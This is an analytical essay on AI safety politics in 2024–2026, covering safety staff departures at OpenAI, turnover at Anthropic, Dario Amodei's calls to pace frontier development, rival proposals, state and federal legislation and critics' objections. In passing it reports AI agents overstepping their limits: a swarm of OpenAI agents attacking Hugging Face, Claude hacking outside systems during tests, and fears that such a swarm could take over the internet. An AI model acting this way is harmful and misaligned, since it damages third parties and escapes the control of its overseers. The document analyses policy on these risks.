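OpenAI lost people over safety much earlier, beginning with the group that founded Anthropic. Jan Leike co-led a team that OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power. He resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. He joined Anthropic that month. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said that by August, nearly half of the roughly 30 employees working on the long-term dangers of AI had left.

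Leike complained about a shortage that company records could confirm or refute. Anthropic's critics mostly object to the strategy itself, and Coxon said he had seen no compromise on safety so far. On this evidence, OpenAI was neglecting its safety staff in 2024 in a way that Anthropic is not in 2026. But Leike could move to a leading company that he considered more careful. Anthropic employees who lose faith in the company have no obvious equivalent to join, so they may be more likely to stay or to leave the frontier companies altogether.

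In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI also required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they already owned. Kokotajlo had refused to sign, although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat after the report. Two months later, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also barred criticism, and said it would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the freedom to warn the public. All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously.

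### Why low turnover is hard to interpret

The table compares the witnesses whose role at Anthropic is public.

| Witness | Time at Anthropic | Position | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendrov | 2022–2023 | Junior employee | Old memories of a much smaller company |
| Sharma | 2023 to February 2026 | Led safeguards research | Gave few specifics |
| Zarkesh | October 2024 to August 2026 | Led an infrastructure team | May have had limited sight of senior decisions |
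| Coxon | Four months in 2026 | Pre-training researcher | Short stay; owned OpenAI shares |
| Hubinger | Still there | Leads alignment science | Works for the company he is judging |

Three former employees described a strained culture to Nolan, but their accounts are harder to assess because readers do not know their jobs or why they left. People who resign and then speak publicly are probably unhappier than those who leave quietly. Employees who stay have usually found some way to believe in their work, and most of them own shares.

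Zarkesh notes that few people leave Anthropic. Contentment could explain this, but so could large unvested share grants. If 5% of Anthropic's 5,000 employees seriously doubted the strategy and 30% of those doubters quit within a year, the company would lose 75 people over its strategy. It would lose the same number if six times as many employees (30%) had doubts but only 5% of them were willing to give up their shares.

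Resignations after the listing should be more informative. Companies often bar staff from selling shares for several months after going public. Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raises the possibility that newly rich staff will leave. If many safety researchers leave as soon as they can sell, money was probably keeping some of them at the company, particularly if they leave at a higher rate than equally rich colleagues in sales or engineering. A rise in departures across the whole company would show only that staff could now afford to stop working.

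Anthropic could also compare employees who do the same job but gained very different amounts of money because they joined a few months apart. It could survey them anonymously on whether they would support a six-month delay. If those with the most to lose were much more opposed, their wealth would probably be affecting their judgement, though the comparison would need to allow for other differences between earlier and later recruits. Pay records would show whether managers earn bonuses or promotions for releasing models on time, and whether anyone earns them for finding a reason to wait. Staffing records would show whether the employees who moved to safety work in November were still doing it a year later.

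Researchers could test Zarkesh's claim about distrust by asking Anthropic's staff to predict how OpenAI's next model and their own will perform in an outside safety assessment, then comparing the predictions with the results. If the staff were consistently too pessimistic about OpenAI's models but accurate about their own, that would support his account. A similar survey at OpenAI would show whether its staff made the same mistake about Anthropic. Embedded evaluators could collect the answers without giving management anyone's name. METR has already interviewed Anthropic's staff about the pace of their work, so the company could allow a study of this kind.

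## How rivals, governments and critics answered the calls for restraint

The public effort to agree on a slowdown began in September 2026, when Dario Amodei asked the whole industry to hold back. Zarkesh fears that distrust will spoil the effort. People could believe Amodei was sincere, agree with him, or do what he asked, and none of these requires the others. For example, a rival may adopt a proposal from a company it distrusts, and a critic may think Amodei is honest but still want someone else to write the rules.

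### What Amodei asked for, and of whom

In the first of his two essays, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had attacked Hugging Face in July. More than 1,200 agents divided the work on a message board, according to 凤凰网's *AI三大死敌罕见联手！马斯克、Aaltman支持Anthropic CEO“全球放缓AI”呼吁* (2026). Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

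He had seen little point in a pause in 2023. The models of the time could not act coherently on their own, so using extra time to study their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought that researchers could learn a lot from current models, and that an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

The September essay proposed embedded evaluators at every frontier company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. In November, Amodei added five principles for an American law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the whole frontier. The table separates what Anthropic has taken on alone from what would bind others.

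| Proposal | What Anthropic does alone | What would bind others |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Admits them | A law requiring them at every frontier company |
| Risk assessments, testing and auditing | Publishes reports under its own safety policy | Common legal requirements |
| Speed limit on AI that improves AI | Waits 14 days | A legal wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days |
| Pacing the frontier | Delays training its next model by at least six weeks | Limits shared by companies in democratic countries |
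| Global coordination | Nothing | Agreements between governments, including China's |

Anthropic's own steps are milder than the ones it wants for everyone. If a company produces a new generation of models every three months, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most 15%, while a 90-day wait could nearly double it. A selfish company would save the stricter steps for a rule that also binds its rivals, but a sincere company might do the same.

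Amodei argues in part that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A proposal that requires little sacrifice is weak evidence of sincerity, but rivals are more likely to accept it.

AI companies cannot easily agree among themselves to delay their products. Such an agreement risks breaking competition law, because a cartel might do the same to keep prices high. Amodei therefore asks for government support, so the most important part of his plan depends on politicians.

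He also supports three bills on China, which Mowshowitz lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. They would tighten export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them. Anthropic's support for these bills is weak evidence of its willingness to accept limits itself, because the bills would mainly restrict Chinese developers and the companies that supply them.

### Agreement within hours

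Sam Altman and Elon Musk both endorsed the September essay on the day it appeared (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Musk posted that Amodei was right, and Altman promised outside evaluators the same employee-level access at OpenAI. Altman also told Fortune that OpenAI might not list its shares in 2026 because of the safety situation, though a company can also have commercial reasons to wait. The Business Times noted that it was unclear how far the companies would go (*Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, 2026).

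Anthropic's standing probably explains only part of this response. Altman said that pacing had been "a primary topic" at OpenAI in the preceding weeks (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow*). OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI's leaders had reason to reconsider their pace before Amodei called for a slowdown.

OpenAI had suggested something similar in May 2023, when it led the market. Its *Governance of superintelligence* called for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems and raised the idea of limiting how fast frontier capabilities could grow each year. No such limit followed, and the next month Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften their AI law. When another company proposed a form of pacing in 2026, its main rival agreed within hours. As with DuPont and the ozone layer, new evidence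 of danger seems to explain the change in response better than the leader's reputation does.

### OpenAI's counter-proposal

In late September, days before Altman was due to brief the United Nations Security Council, OpenAI put forward its own plan, asking the United States to lead global standards for frontier and self-improving AI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*). In November, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki wanted shared limits based on perplexity, the measure of text prediction that Zarkesh discusses.

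If a model gives the correct next words probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

For four words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, the product is 1/1,024 and the perplexity is about 5.7. This is equivalent, on average, to choosing among five or six equally likely words. More capable models usually have lower perplexity, so an agreement could forbid companies to go below a set perplexity until they had shown that their safeguards worked.

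A numerical limit on how well models predict text is easier to check than a general promise, but it has weaknesses. Companies would have to test their models on the same text, keep that text out of training, and allow for the different ways their models divide text into pieces. Later stages of training can also make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a company that relied heavily on those stages could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

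On 30 November, the day Amodei published his five principles, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed evolving limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people. Their proposal, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, called for proof of adequate safeguards before each new threshold. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism would be fair if each company decided when to loosen its own limit, but much less so if a regulator decided.

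Amodei's waiting period limits how quickly each model can help build the next, while OpenAI's threshold limits how capable a model can become before its developer proves it safe. A law could include both, but the two companies have endorsed different measures and have not yet agreed on a common one.

Relations between them remain poor. On 25 November, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reported that Amodei had accused rival AI leaders of "vibes-based" positioning. But companies can reach an agreement without much trust if outsiders can check it. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that Anthropic would keep a promise out of conviction, and that evaluators would prevent 80% of the cheating that would otherwise occur. The rival should then expect Anthropic to comply with a probability of

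0.3 + (0.7 × 0.8) = 86%

Doubling the rival's trust to 60% would raise this only to 92%. Without evaluators, the same change would raise it from 30% to 60%. These numbers are invented, but they show why embedded evaluators matter more to an agreement than anyone's opinion of Amodei's character.

### Whether rivals copy good practice

If Amodei is right about the race to the top, rivals should copy Anthropic more readily when it leads. The table compares cases from different stages of Anthropic's rise.

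| What Anthropic did | Its position | What OpenAI did | Another likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework, September 2023 | Well behind | Published its own within three months | A British request to AI companies before a summit |
| Widened its exception for careless rivals, October 2024 | Behind in revenue and value | Adopted a similar one six months later | The same competition |
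| Strengthened biological safeguards, May 2025 | Behind in revenue and value | Took a similar step two months later | Its own models had become more capable |
| Refused the Pentagon's terms, February 2026 | Behind in revenue and value, ahead in capability | Signed its own deal within hours, then tightened it | Public criticism of that deal |
| Promised embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Roughly level | Promised the same within hours | The attack on Hugging Face |

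Safety frameworks are the strongest evidence for the theory. Anthropic started the trend while it was far behind, using an idea that METR had helped develop. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, the same month that 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised governments they would publish frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Several did so only as the deadline approached. Anthropic's example gave them something to copy, but the deadline probably explains the timing better than a wish to attract recruits or customers.

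OpenAI responded fastest in 2026, when Anthropic was close to the front. This is poor evidence that Anthropic's influence grew with its lead, because promising access to evaluators takes an afternoon, while writing a framework takes months. OpenAI has also moved away from Anthropic on some issues. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI stopped supporting export controls while Anthropic continued to support them.

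Companies can copy weaker safety practices as easily as stronger ones. OpenAI may have decided independently to make an exception to its rules when rivals are careless, but Anthropic's earlier exception at least made that decision easier to defend. Customers can also push standards down, and rivals that cite Anthropic's strict biological safeguards as a reason to buy from them instead evidently hope customers will.

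Mowshowitz raises another doubt about Amodei's stories of recruits who tell other companies why they chose Anthropic. Candidates may praise Anthropic's safety practices partly to seem a good fit, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much those practices matter in hiring. That mistake would still raise standards for a while, but the effect might fade once rivals noticed that candidates cared more about pay or interesting work.

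OpenAI may also have influenced Anthropic, since it was the first of the two to delay training in 2026. But nobody has shown that its delay led to Anthropic's, and both companies may have been responding to the same incidents.

### California and the White House

In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe. Anthropic asked for amendments, including one to prevent the state from acting before any harm had occurred. After legislators accepted many of them, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

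A year later Anthropic endorsed a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version at a time when supporting AI regulation was politically dangerous. The law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which weakens the charge that Anthropic wanted to keep out new competitors.

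But the law required little that Anthropic was not already doing. The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, about eight minutes of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode AI, points out that Anthropic then wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework", which he says is weaker than the company's main safety policy and has no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses its models internally. Amodei says the separate document is necessary for flexibility. Having two documents lets Anthropic promise more in its own policy than it is legally bound to do.

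Calling for restraint was politically risky. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to shape regulation in its own favour. A week later, Amodei defended the company's record in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) and said he strongly agreed with recent comments on AI by Vice President JD Vance. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a political group that supports AI regulation. Greg Brockman had earlier helped to fund a group with more than $100 million that campaigns against strict state laws. He has since co-signed OpenAI's call for limits, but his past donations are a reason to wait and see which bills he supports.

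Relations with the White House became worse before they improved. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) traces six months that began with Amodei's 19,000-word essay of warnings and ended with the June order restricting access to Fable and Mythos. Stan calls the order a White House shutdown, and Anthropic fought it. Officials who are persuaded that a technology is dangerous will not necessarily leave its maker in charge of the precautions.

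By autumn the government had moved closer to Amodei's proposals. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended industry-wide measures similar to embedded evaluators, and the administration set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. These are early versions of his first and third steps. His second step, limits on speed that bind every company, is much harder and needs a law.

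### The leaked bill

Anthropic's draft of a federal AI law damaged its credibility among safety advocates more than most of its commercial decisions did. The company had shared the bill with a few congressional offices, and in mid-October someone leaked it to the press. It would have overridden, or preempted, significant parts of state AI law. Calvin thought some of its wording was meant to stop states from blocking dangerous models, and that the bill would make it extremely hard for the federal government to block them. Mowshowitz found it stronger in some ways than an existing proposal, the Frontier Act, and weaker in others. He doubted that it was clearly better than no law at all.

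Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft translated the company's published ideas into legal language and left out some things it wanted. He said the proposals on pacing were too new to include. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that by circulating a bill, a company states what it is asking for. Legislators treat the bill as a starting point and bargain down from there.

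Six weeks later Amodei took a firmer position. He wrote that federal law should mainly set a minimum, and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also wrote that obeying the law should not protect AI companies from lawsuits over harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with both points. Amodei had opposed preemption in 2025 too, but that attempt would have blocked state laws without replacing them with federal rules, so supporting a trade of state laws for federal rules in October did not flatly contradict his earlier opposition.

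The critics may have changed Anthropic's position, but so may the November elections. Parekh reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which makes a broad override of state law harder to pass. A company that changes its lobbying when its first plan becomes impossible has not necessarily changed its mind. If Anthropic opposed a future bill that preempted state laws but otherwise suited it, that would be much better evidence that it had changed its mind.

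Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that it may face political backlash. Companies selling shares list nearly every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how much Anthropic expects to suffer for its views. But it does make it harder for investors to complain later if the company's politics cost them money.

Some politicians want more than Amodei has asked for. The British politician Darren Jones has called for a new multinational treaty on the development of superintelligence, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. But Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, has been on the opposite side from Amodei all year over China and freely available models, according to Parekh. Nvidia makes its money from the computing power that AI developers buy, so it has a strong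 reason to resist anything that slows them down.

### Objections to who sets the pace

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, thinks Amodei believes what he says. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he objects to letting the leading AI company decide how fast the whole industry should move. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, that the company can revise them when they become inconvenient, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

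Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An equally skilled evaluator earning $80,000 would sit beside much richer colleagues and might soon apply to join them. If Anthropic's backers paid the evaluators as well as the staff, the evaluators would depend on the people whose company they were checking. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001.

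Amodei's plan partly answers this objection, because he wants the law to require evaluators at every frontier company. It does not fully settle who should employ them or what happens when they find something wrong. A public agency could pay them, bar them for some years from joining the companies they inspect, and fine any company that obstructed them. Karpf calls Amodei's ideas "potentially good", so changes like these might persuade him to support the measure without changing his view of the company.

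Calvin's criticism is about consistency. Four of the nine items on his list concern Anthropic's growth: its own chip team, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research, and Claude's leading role in 26% of AI development tasks. Amodei answered that these were ordinary business and began before he called for pacing. That explains why Anthropic made the deals but does not resolve the concern, because the computing power will still arrive and the company will have to pay for it. A better defence is that a company can prepare to compete while asking for a rule that would limit everyone. If so, Calvin's list is a reason not to expect much restraint from Anthropic alone, but it is little evidence of whether the company would obey a common rule.

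Anthropic's statement to Congress about its own incidents is harder to excuse. The company said that incidents in which Claude hacked outside systems were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of a test, and later dropped that position. Amodei admits that this is one of three episodes Anthropic could have handled better. In his September essay, he had urged every company to treat the Hugging Face attack as though it had happened to them. A company that plays down its own incidents weakens the evidence its call for restraint depends on.

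### Objections to Anthropic itself

Nate Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, writing as So8res (2026), he judges Anthropic by its leaders' own beliefs. He says he is unsure whether it is moral to build such a dangerous technology because you think you can do it more safely than others. But he argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary.

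Amodei could reply that he is trying to do this in his essays by asking governments to end the conditions that force companies to race. Soares also wants plainer speech. When the broadcaster Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei talked instead about the resignation of Jacob Coxon, and said Coxon was not mainly worried about Anthropic. Coxon disowned that account almost immediately. By Soares' account, the closest Amodei came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". A chief executive preparing a share sale has reasons to choose his words carefully, but if he softens the warning when asked directly, listeners may reasonably conclude that the danger is smaller than his policies imply.

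On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised the broadest attack, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement "yet races to build it first", uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and has lobbied for rules that suit it. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the centre also accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

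The signatories include Soares, the founders of groups that want to pause AI, and Oliver Hart, one of the economists who described how companies drift away from their shareholders' principles. They also include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Bootleggers and Baptists, people who support the same cause out of self-interest and principle respectively, can unite against a company as well as behind a law. Some of the signatories have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, and Thomas Wolf's company, Hugging Face, distributes freely available models that strict regulation might restrict.

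The statement's claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly" is unfair about the main change. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it published that decision and defended it at length. The charge about lobbying is partly right. Anthropic sought to narrow SB 1047 and circulated a bill that would have overridden state laws, but it also supported SB 53 when its largest rivals did not. The signatories' best point is that Anthropic benefits from a reputation for safety while telling investors that it needs recursive self-improvement to compete. Amodei responds with his "race to the top" argument, but rivals' conduct supports only a weak version of it.

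Other critics reject the way Anthropic describes the danger. AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, as saying that Anthropic has always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to present harms, such as chatbots' everyday errors. She regards its reputation for caution as a "veneer of safety". People who share her view could accept the arguments in Amodei's essays and still think he had chosen the wrong priorities, because pausing before AI can improve AI would do little about fraud committed with models already on sale.

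### Distrust of the company and support for limits

*The MisAnthropic Statement* does not propose a rule, which is probably why people with opposite aims could sign it. Verdon would presumably oppose Amodei's speed limit because it would slow AI down, while the signatories who want a pause would be more likely to call it too weak. A member of Congress would therefore be wrong to count every signature as opposition to regulation.

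OpenAI's Altman agreed with Amodei about pacing and promised to copy one of his measures, though neither man seems to trust the other much. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment of agreement between competing companies, but noted that other forces were still pushing for speed. OpenAI had little to lose by agreeing in principle, since any limit that bound it would also bind Anthropic.

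Advocates of limits who distrust Anthropic may help its cause more than its admirers do. When Amodei asks for a 90-day wait, listeners have to consider whether it would protect his company's position. They have less reason to suspect an academic who thinks Anthropic is reckless and asks for the same wait. Health charities backed tobacco regulation without trusting Philip Morris, and safety groups could likewise support a wait while demanding that the government, rather than Anthropic, choose the evaluators and decide how long the wait lasts.
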